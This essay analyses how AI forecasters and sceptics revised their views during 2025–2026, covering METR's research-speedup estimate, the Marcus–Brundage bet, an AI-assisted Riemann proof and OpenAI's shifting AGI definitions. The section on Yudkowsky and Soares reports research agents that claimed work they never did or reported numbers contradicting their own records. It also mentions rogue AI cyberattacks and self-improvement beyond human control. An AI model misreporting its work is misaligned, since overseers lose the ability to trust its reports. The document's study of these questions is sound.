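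Doubling overall progress would take about ten times as much research labor, according to a very uncertain estimate by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is a colleague of the METR team but did not work on the report. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms sped up, they had to improve more than twice as fast, by a factor she puts at 2 to 3 after allowing for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, research output is the square root of labor times computing power, so labor must grow by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. She raises the estimate to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at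 about 12.

Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had estimated the coding speedup at a factor of 2. Coding is only part of research, so the numbers don't measure quite the same thing, but the difference suggests why the report surprised him. He had discounted what Anthropic's employees said about themselves, and by Cotra's estimate, he did so too much.

### Keeping only the runs that match

Lifland and colleagues used METR's figures to calculate that AI had accelerated progress 1.7-fold. METR measured an excess of 0.9 over the old pace, and 80% of that is 0.72, which brings the total to about 1.7 times the old pace. They calculated that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The 1.7 refers to overall progress, so it can't be compared directly with the scenario's progress multiplier, which covers only algorithms. In February, they had judged reality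 to be furthest behind the scenario on coding uplift, which was at 17% of what they had predicted.

In their August forecasts, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. The model simulates the future many times, each time drawing different values for uncertain quantities, such as how quickly AI acquires "research taste" (the ability to choose good experiments). Each run has its own acceleration in November 2026 and its own date for a SAR. To update the model, the authors kept only the runs whose acceleration matched METR's estimate and looked at their SAR dates.

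This is a way of applying Bayes' rule in which only the runs that match the evidence keep their weight. An invented set of 1,000 runs shows the effect.

| Type of run | Number | Acceleration in May 2026 | Acceleration in November 2026 | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 970 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2029 or later |
| Very steep | 20 | 1.1 | 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Steep | 10 | 1.2 | 1.7 | August 2027 |

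Before filtering, the median is 2029 or later. Keeping only the runs at 1.7 in November leaves 30 and moves the median to February 2027, the same median the authors got from the real model. The median moves earlier because most of the remaining runs reached 1.7 through very rapid recent growth. In the typical remaining run, AI already matched a median human researcher in research taste by September, and a SAR was only a few months away.

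The authors then added an estimate that the acceleration had been 1.2 in May, meaning AI was already speeding up research by 20%. In the invented example, this removes the very steep runs and moves the median later, to August 2027. A higher figure for May delays the forecast because it means the speedup grew more slowly to reach 70% by November, and slower growth means a later arrival.

Filtering assumes that the model is sound and that one of its unusual runs matches reality. The authors acknowledge that the model itself may be wrong when an observation falls in the top 4% of its predictions. They looked for a flaw and reached no firm conclusion. The observation may also be wrong. The model gave a 4% chance to a true acceleration of 1.7 or more. Raising that to at least 50% would require METR's finding to be at least 24 times as likely if the acceleration was that high as if it was lower.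 It is hard to treat the estimate as evidence that strong when METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speedup of 1.3.

They settled on a less extreme forecast than the filtered model's, saying only that a SAR will probably arrive sometime in 2027. They also used several simpler methods, which mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One extends the recent trend in research taste and needs no further speedup from automation, so a reader who doubts METR's 80% can still arrive at late 2027. But several of these methods, like the filtered model, depend on information from Anthropic, such as its staff's reports of their own speedup and its chart of how much research it has automated. The agreement among the methods is therefore weaker support than it appears.

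Davidson argues that the evidence still matters even if AI contributed less than METR thinks. In that case, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also sped up a lot, each unit of research effort must be yielding more progress than before, which would also make a later acceleration more likely. Even so, he is less confident than the *AI 2027* group that progress will keep speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of the revisions were months late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their own pace.

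### Whether the series is symmetric

Kokotajlo and Lifland look good on direction and on speed. Kokotajlo moved his median later in the same month that GPT-5 disappointed people, and he moved it earlier within days of METR's report. He had lengthened his timelines while AI progress was speeding up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that time horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. But Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments for much faster progress, perhaps reaching eight-hour tasks by August, and that hadn't happened. Kokotajlo recommended this analysis when he lengthened his timelines. Someone who only wanted to defend *AI 2027* could have cited the faster doubling as a success.

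Their plan for quarterly updates, announced in April, helps too, because forecasters who choose when to revise can wait for convenient news. But the August update was late, and the November one came early, with a warning that the authors had hurried and might have made mistakes.

The size of the revisions is harder to defend than their direction. In August, Lifland put the chance of an AC by June 2027 at 10%, and his median was January 2030. In November, he thought that a SAR, the later milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. No disappointment in 2025 moved his forecast that far in three months. The METR report may have been stronger evidence than anything in 2025, since METR had interviews and internal data from a leading company as well as benchmark scores. But the authors set so many of the model's inputs by judgment that an outsider can't tell how much of the revision came from stronger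 evidence and how much from a change in how readily they accepted it. When critics of the first model raised a similar problem, Lifland conceded that he had probably tuned its inputs to some extent to fit his beliefs.

### Shared evidence or imitation

Other forecasters moved in the same directions at about the same times. In April 2026, one of them charted the AGI forecasts of people who had published at least two, with dates and some indication of uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their forecasts earlier. In 2025, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the crowd on the prediction site Metaculus moved later, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did, and only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised moved earlier, including the chart's maker. The chart is rough because its maker rounded the forecasts to four dates, guessed at some uncertainty ranges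 and treated several definitions of AGI as equivalent.

Good evidence should move many forecasters the same way, and they had much of the same evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong signs of a speedup in three of four measures, including METR's time horizons, and attributed it mainly to reasoning models. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that growth in the leading companies' combined revenue also rose, from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of that rise comes from averaging. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic's share grows, even if neither company speeds up. Forecasters who missed this would all have made the same mistake without copying one another.

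Some revisions also show signs of imitation. Kokotajlo's revision in August 2025 followed a conversation with Greenblatt, and a year later he chose a longer doubling time for uplift partly out of deference to Greenblatt and Lifland. The April 2026 update gave some weight to company researchers who expected automation even sooner. The chart's maker wrote that seeing other people's revisions was a reason to revise now.

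Deferring to well-informed people is sensible unless it leads a forecaster to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a new METR result has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises a forecaster's credence from 20% to 43%. A colleague reads the same result and also becomes more confident. If the forecaster treats the colleague's update as separate evidence of equal strength, the forecaster's credence rises again, to 69%.

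If the forecasters had only copied one another, their disagreements would also have disappeared, but some persisted. Kokotajlo and Lifland had worked together for years, yet in August 2026 their medians for an AC were still more than two years apart. Todd went against the trend in 2025. Davidson and Mowshowitz read the same report as the *AI 2027* group in November, but neither drew conclusions as strong as the group's. Shared evidence therefore explains most of the movement better than copying does, though some double counting is likely. This explanation is weakest for the *AI 2027* group, whose members' forecasts converged within five days of METR's report.

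### From a forecast to a plan

The AI Futures Project's recommendation has changed less than its dates. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and presented as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China act together to delay it until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin. In the scenario, American officials hesitate to slow down alone because they expect China to continue. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the aim as slowing superintelligence so that the world is ready for it.

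The November post announcing the new forecast also called for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, with an international agreement to follow. The plan already included the agreement, but the urgency and the emphasis on companies stopping before governments had reached a deal were new. The authors' reasons for wanting a slowdown mostly predated METR's report. They believe that companies don't know how to make a SAR safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training one.

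Readers have reason to be suspicious when a group publishes a forecast and a demand together, because an early date makes the demand more persuasive. The timing weakens that suspicion somewhat. The group spent most of the year before July 2026 writing its plan, and for much of that time its published timelines were getting longer, which critics took as a retreat. The group evidently didn't think it needed a 2027 date to argue for a slowdown.

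The recommendation does make the forecast harder to score. The authors expect a SAR in 2027 only if there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown". They stated this condition in advance, unlike most of Tetlock's experts who blamed unmet conditions for a failed forecast. But they didn't say how much of a slowdown would count as substantial. If companies slow down a little and no SAR has appeared by the end of 2027, the authors and their critics could disagree about whether the forecast failed.

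## How sceptics and pessimists answered evidence against them

*AI 2027* gives dates, so anyone can see when its forecasters change them. Gary Marcus, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mostly don't give dates. Their main claims are about what language models can't do, how slowly societies adopt new technology and how a superintelligence would behave. To find out whether evidence affects such claims, an outsider has to compare what these writers said before and after unwelcome news.

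### Ten tasks for AI

Marcus has made part of his scepticism testable. On December 30, 2024, he announced a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they bet on. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

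A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work. AI can therefore pass a task that no company has attempted. Ten separate systems wouldn't count, though some tailoring is fine. The two men later made the obituary task harder by raising the standard to that of the *New York Times*, and made the mathematics task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to it.

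Taken at face value, the odds make sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% sure of winning, while Marcus needs only a 9% chance. The announcement therefore warns readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from them. Early forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. A win for Marcus would thus support the crowd's view over Brundage's, since the crowd thought it at least nine times as likely as Brundage's odds implied. It would do little to support Marcus's view over the crowd's, since even if he had been certain of winning, he would have thought it only 1.2 times as likely as the crowd did.

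Marcus also needs AI to fail at only three of the ten tasks. The tasks include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel, and he wins if AI fails at those three but can do the other seven. The number of tasks AI can do will therefore be more informative than who wins.

Jessica Taylor's review judged Marcus's prediction about these tasks correct as of the end of 2025. On September 2, 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number solved "still looks to be approximately zero", but he didn't go through the tasks one by one. Only the mathematics task has a numerical pass mark, so the verdicts on most of the others depend on how many errors the judges will tolerate. On programming, for example, Narayanan wrote later that month that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies, but that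 problems with quality and maintenance remain.

| Task | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Depends on the judges' test |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond the literal text | Depends on the judges' test; early Metaculus forecasters gave it 99% by 2030 |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality with no invented facts | Disputed; Marcus says AI still makes things up |
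| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Mixed; in Cotra's August review, AI passed on Pokémon but not on Slay the Spire 2 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Disputed, for the same reason as obituaries |
| Write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines for a non-expert | Doubtful on "bug-free" |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help | Probably not |
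| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | Probably not |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable in mathematics, unlikely elsewhere |
| Convert published proofs into a form a computer can check | Probably yes, since November |

On a strict reading, Marcus could defend "approximately zero" in early September. The last task became much harder to deny on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, and it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code people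 had ever written, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers.

The proof also required much of the skill that the bet tests. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who told *Quanta* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Lean's library of existing mathematics, mathlib, has only a little over two million lines, so Claude almost certainly had to translate a large body of published work. The bet between Marcus and Brundage requires less. AI must convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the results those papers rely on must already be in the library or need only limited extra reading. Getting all 20 right across unrelated fields is a slightly different achievement, so the judges could still rule that AI has not done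 it. But AI has now most likely completed at least one of the bet's tasks, and this is one of the four that the bettors placed at the limit of what the most proficient humans can do.

### The reply to the Riemann proof

*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), published two days after the announcement, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misinterpreting it. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and as far as Marcus could tell, current AI couldn't have done it alone. Marcus also argued that the work depended on Lean and mathlib, and that fields such as medicine have nothing like them. He compared the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, an amazing use of brute force that didn't carry over to much else. He added that the proof was hardly elegant, that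 he had heard of no new techniques in it, and that Anthropic's share price had barely moved.

Marcus's best argument is the one about checking. He cites a 2024 post in which he predicted that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, so the argument predates the proof and deserves some weight. It also fits his older view that language models need help from systems that handle explicit symbols, although Lean mainly rejects wrong steps, and Claude and Alpöge still had to find the right ones. But the argument doesn't favor Marcus over people who expect fast progress, because many of them, including Cotra, hold the same view about checking.

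In 2024 Marcus's bet listed formalising proofs among ten signs of general intelligence, and its revised rules let AI rely on existing libraries. Yet in 2026 he argued that the achievement wasn't general partly because it relied on an existing Lean library. The two positions are compatible, because he never said that one task out of ten would show generality. But then he should raise his count of completed tasks from about zero to about one, and his reply doesn't mention the bet.

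The point about human guidance was also partly on record. The bet requires "little or no human involvement" for Nobel-caliber discoveries, though not for converting proofs, so Marcus can fairly say that the Riemann proof doesn't pass the discovery task. But guidance doesn't explain much of AI's success in mathematics. Torres notes that *Quanta* contrasted Alpöge's months of work with Claude with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Perhaps only the hardest problems need an expert, but that would be a claim about the models of 2026, and a later model could refute it by proving something comparable from one prompt.

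The Deep Blue comparison is weaker. In September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had called OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Scientific American took that to mean a major change in how people think about machine intelligence, nearly the opposite of what Marcus meant. Because the analogy suits both sides, it can't be evidence for either. Deep Blue could also only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic was claiming Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code.

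The bet did not cover Marcus's remaining arguments. Two days after a proof of 17 million lines appeared, nobody could know which ideas it contained, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that distilling them would take years. The share price doesn't measure generality, and a rise might not have impressed Marcus, who had complained in September that Musk makes predictions to drive up his stock.

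In the reply, Marcus doesn't name any belief he changed. If the proof surprised him, he must have thought it unlikely because of some assumption about language models. Naming that assumption would have been an update. If "amazing" only expressed admiration, an earlier statement that language models could do such a thing would help his case.

### Neither a disappointment nor a breakthrough

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give less weight to capabilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they restate their thesis as a long causal chain from better models to effects on society. They argue that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, and that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology itself, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

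This led Narayanan and Kapoor to turn down support. After GPT-5 disappointed people, interest in their essay surged. *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*, a sympathetic newsletter essay, cited the model as an example of events confirming their argument. They found this reaction strange. They predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a disappointing model shouldn't persuade anyone that they are right. By the same reasoning, they wrote, a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view.

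In Bayesian terms, they gave both events a likelihood ratio of about 1. This is an unusually clear case of equal treatment, and they announced it when the news favoured them. It also means that fewer events can count against their thesis. They write that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological" and that they themselves regard it as a very weak claim. They argue that it is worth stating because people who expect superintelligence reject it. But two groups can disagree deeply about the long run and still expect the same observations for years.

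In July 2025, Kapoor attended a two-day workshop with Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* group and Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The two groups then published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both groups expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world in early 2029 would look basically as it did in 2025. They also agreed that AI might by then match the best humans on most existing benchmarks but still be unable to book a flight reliably.

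Narayanan and Kapoor did accept one clear test of their view. They said that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". Critics may have to wait until about 2035 for the result.

Evidence against two of the shared expectations has appeared much sooner. The groups wrote that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". OpenAI's results from single prompts count against this if mathematics is a science and working from one prompt is independent enough. The groups also wrote that, before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research would speed it up but "not dramatically so". METR's report on Anthropic now puts that in doubt. The groups gave no figure for "dramatically", so both can say they were right. Both should score the statement's predictions, since they signed it jointly.

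### An exception for self-improving AI

Recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay hardly mentioned, has become central to their argument. In September 2025 they wrote that their thesis held even if AI began to improve itself, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are external. In a footnote they added that they might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement. Narayanan (2026) made this exception part of his main claim in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference, where he said the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through self-improvement. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organization called STABL, whose first agenda question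 is how to measure progress toward self-improving AI.

This may well be an evidence-driven update. They had already named one development as most likely to prove them wrong, and as AI took over more of the work at AI companies, they paid more attention to that development and set out to measure it. But the new wording could also protect the thesis. If a framework holds except when there is a discontinuity, no discontinuity can refute it unless its authors say beforehand what would count as one.

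Narayanan has been more specific about what wouldn't count as evidence against his view. When Anthropic published a chart in September 2026 showing how much of its work AI was doing, he replied that handing tasks to AI is different from automating them, that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress, let alone self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. He predicted that even complete automation of tasks in most cognitive jobs would bring no discontinuity, because people would still do the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. He cited software companies as a precedent, saying that AI writes nearly all the code at many of them, but they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster.

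Rapid mass replacement of office workers would refute that prediction. His position on self-improvement is less definite. He describes "full" self-improvement as a closed loop in which people could lose control, and he wants regulators to focus on it. He also argues that it wouldn't necessarily lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks would still be external. Full self-improvement is therefore the one development that might invalidate the framework, but it might also leave it intact, and he gives no probability for either outcome.

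### Two papers by AI agents

Narayanan and Kapoor have also helped to build a test that could produce evidence against their views. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling a language model's personality, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it has seen before. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. A researcher from each original team then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

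Both graders rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines, but their judgment was poor. The agent working on personality set aside 42 hours for open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests, and both spent less than half of the $3,000. When automated reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on.

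Twelve of the coauthors had written down what they expected before seeing any results (one skipped some questions).

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Median 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better | Two clear rejections |
| Median 60% chance of minor findings that interest the original authors | Happened |
| 10 of 12 expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't take | Happened |
| 9 of 11 expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix | Didn't happen |

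The typical coauthor had thought rejection 70% likely, so the headline result should hardly have changed the coauthors' minds. But Kirgis and colleagues say plainly that they were too pessimistic about the engineering, and that error should have moved them toward expecting faster automation.

The study has obvious weaknesses. It covers only two questions, and the graders, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. Some experts thought a more tightly controlled setup would fix part of the problem, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool and saw nearly all the same failures.

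Researchers outside the group have found similar limits. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently invented. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents write 15 papers each, following up on the work of scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions.

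None of this contradicts METR's finding about Anthropic. AI can speed up research a great deal by doing the engineering and optimizing whatever a computer can measure, while people choose the questions. Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research. If optimizing measurable targets is enough for self-improvement, agents could keep failing tests like this one until the framework no longer holds.

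In his September note, Narayanan set these results aside because AI might soon overcome the limitations, and he argued on other grounds. This is candid, but it makes the tests less important to his thesis. The team plans to repeat them regularly with newer models, but if graders accept an agent's paper in 2027, he can point out that he never relied on the failures. The repeats would test the thesis better if he and Kapoor first wrote down how much an acceptance would change their estimate of the chance that they're wrong, as participants in the 2023 study of AI risk did for their cruxes.

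### What slow diffusion rules out before the 2030s

The slow-diffusion thesis rules out some events before 2030, such as the sudden replacement of most office workers, but its main rivals didn't predict them by 2026 either. A better test would be an event that others think could happen soon and that Narayanan and Kapoor have said would count against them.

In 2025, Narayanan named a development that would change his view. He and Cotra were discussing whether AI must learn from failures in the real world, which takes time, in a published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Cotra asked about a general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 and could send emails and book flights well enough that people would want to use it. Narayanan answered that this would "significantly change my evaluation", according to *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind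 Narayanan*. It would mean that developers had overcome half a dozen barriers, including unreliability and cost, in a year or two. His answer committed him to a deadline of the end of December 2026, but "well enough that you'd want to use it" has no threshold, so he and his critics may disagree about whether anything qualified.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasting tournaments can test the first prediction now, but the result will depend on what help the human side may use. The original prediction allows "simple automated tools", which makes for a fair contest. In the 2025 guide, though, they stress that human ability includes mastery of tools, including AI. If the human team could consult the best available AI, the AI alone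 would have little chance of beating it, and the prediction could hardly fail.

Scott Alexander proposes a direct measure, the "diffusion gap", in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. It is the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point at which AI does half of them. Alexander thinks the gap could be very short, while Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably expect it to last many years. Nobody can measure it until such AI exists. If that happens in 2028, the answer will come in the early 2030s. If it doesn't happen until 2040, people could argue about slow diffusion for another 15 years without being able to measure the gap.

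### Yudkowsky and Soares on warning signs

Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is about a superintelligence that nobody has built, so present-day events bear on it only indirectly. Yudkowsky treated the Riemann proof as relevant to the claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him calling the proof the result people had most often named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky argued that the methods should make AI very good at anything it can definitely test, including building better AI. He compared this to a company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that may lead there.

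He was careful about the earlier mathematical results, even though they would have helped his case. He allowed that, until then, people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But his statement that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance needs dated examples, and the quoted passage has none. In the 2023 study of AI risk, the median concerned participant expected to be slightly *less* worried if AI solved novel mathematical problems. If an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is bad news, then each year in which AI worked on famous problems without proving it should have been slightly good news.

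The proof is also evidence about AI's abilities, and so a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but it reveals very little about whether developers can control what such an AI would want. For that, people look at how models behave, and the two studies of research agents had contrasting results. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that their agents hid or misrepresented results. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. Welleck found that 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because an agent had claimed work it never did or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. Anyone who cites Welleck's result as a sign that developers can't make AI honest should count Kirgis and colleagues' result as a sign that sometimes they can, though with less weight because it comes from only a handful of runs.

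If the rogue cyberattacks that helped to change Amodei's mind count as evidence of danger, periods without such attacks also have to count as evidence of safety, though perhaps only weak evidence. A pessimist can reasonably argue that a model too weak to overpower its makers will usually behave well whatever its goals are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year without a serious incident is 90% likely if developers can give AI the goals they intend, and 80% likely if they can't. Someone who is 95% sure that they can't should lower that estimate only slightly, to 94.4%, after a quiet year, and raise it to 97.4% after a year with a serious incident. Ten quiet years would bring it down to about 85% if each were separate evidence. The pessimist may reply that they aren't separate, because the same weakness explains all ten.

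That reply is fair. Even Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, in their joint statement with the *AI 2027* authors, that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. The reply becomes defensive when someone treats every escape as proof of bad goals and every cooperative model as biding its time. Yudkowsky and Soares could rule that out by saying how much a given record of good behavior, in models of a given strength, would lower their estimate.

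### Surviving a test and avoiding one

A theory can go unrefuted because it has passed tests or because nobody has been able to run one. We can tell which by looking at what its opponents expected. Brundage accepted ten-to-one odds, so if AI can do only five of the ten tasks at the end of 2027, Marcus's view will have survived a test that a well-informed opponent expected it to fail. The slow-diffusion thesis has faced a weaker test so far, since even *AI 2027* predicted that the world would look fairly normal in 2026. It will be at much greater risk of refutation if *AI 2027* is right that a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, because the two theories then make very different predictions about what the year will look like.

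Yudkowsky and Soares can't offer a decisive test of their final claim, because that would require building a superintelligence, which they want governments to prevent. They are right that the lack of a test is a bad reason to build one. But it means that the absence of a refutation isn't evidence for or against the claim, and that their case depends on the steps leading up to it. Researchers can test some of those steps on existing models, including the claim that training doesn't give an AI the goals its developers chose.

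## Changes in what AGI is said to mean

Marcus and Brundage wrote down what would count as general AI before they bet on it. Few people who forecast AGI do that, and the term has never had a single meaning. An overview by METR quotes a 1997 definition from work on international security, which required AI to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described five levels of AGI, the lowest of which required AI only to match unskilled people. The same year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI had already arrived. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that they thought language models qualified because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

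AGI has so many definitions that a forecaster whose predicted date has passed can usually defend the forecast by choosing one that fits, and a critic can reject it by choosing another.

### OpenAI, from 2018 to 2026

OpenAI has left the longest paper trail.

| Date | Criterion for AGI | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not stated |
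| 2023 | AI can earn early investors their maximum return, about $100 billion | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI declares it, and an expert panel verifies it |
| April 2026 | None in the contract | Nobody |
| September 2026 | A "mission concept or spiritual concept" | Each user |

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter also promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. That promise depended on the definition, because the typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and nobody can estimate that chance without knowing what counts as success.

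Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, needed a more concrete definition of AGI, because a clause in their agreement would end its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traces the clause through the companies' announcements and press coverage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. The Decoder describes this as an addition to the charter's test rather than a replacement for it. Either way, AI could outperform every human and still not be AGI under the contract, for instance if competition kept its price too low to generate those profits. OpenAI didn't expect to make an annual profit until 2029.

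Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Then OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI didn't state in the announcement what criterion the panel would use.

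Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months earlier. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" at that point, as The Decoder reported. This target has a date but can't fail, because its authors will choose the criterion when the date arrives. (The *AI 2027* authors have also switched milestones, but they published a definition with each one.)

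In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft stated that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. On April 26, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) mentioned AGI twice without defining it, and promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison had to infer from that phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Contract terms aren't operating principles, so Altman didn't strictly break his promise, but the announcement was not very transparent.

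OpenAI's leaders kept using the term AGI. In a podcast summarized by 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman said that AGI was very near and that GPT-5.6 was close to the threshold, which implies that he had a threshold in mind. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he explained that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post based partly on the Guardian's coverage, reports that around the start of September he said on another podcast that AGI was "like an irrelevant marketing term".

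On September 3, OpenAI launched its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he thought people might look back on it as the arrival of AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman confirmed Willison's inference by answering that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

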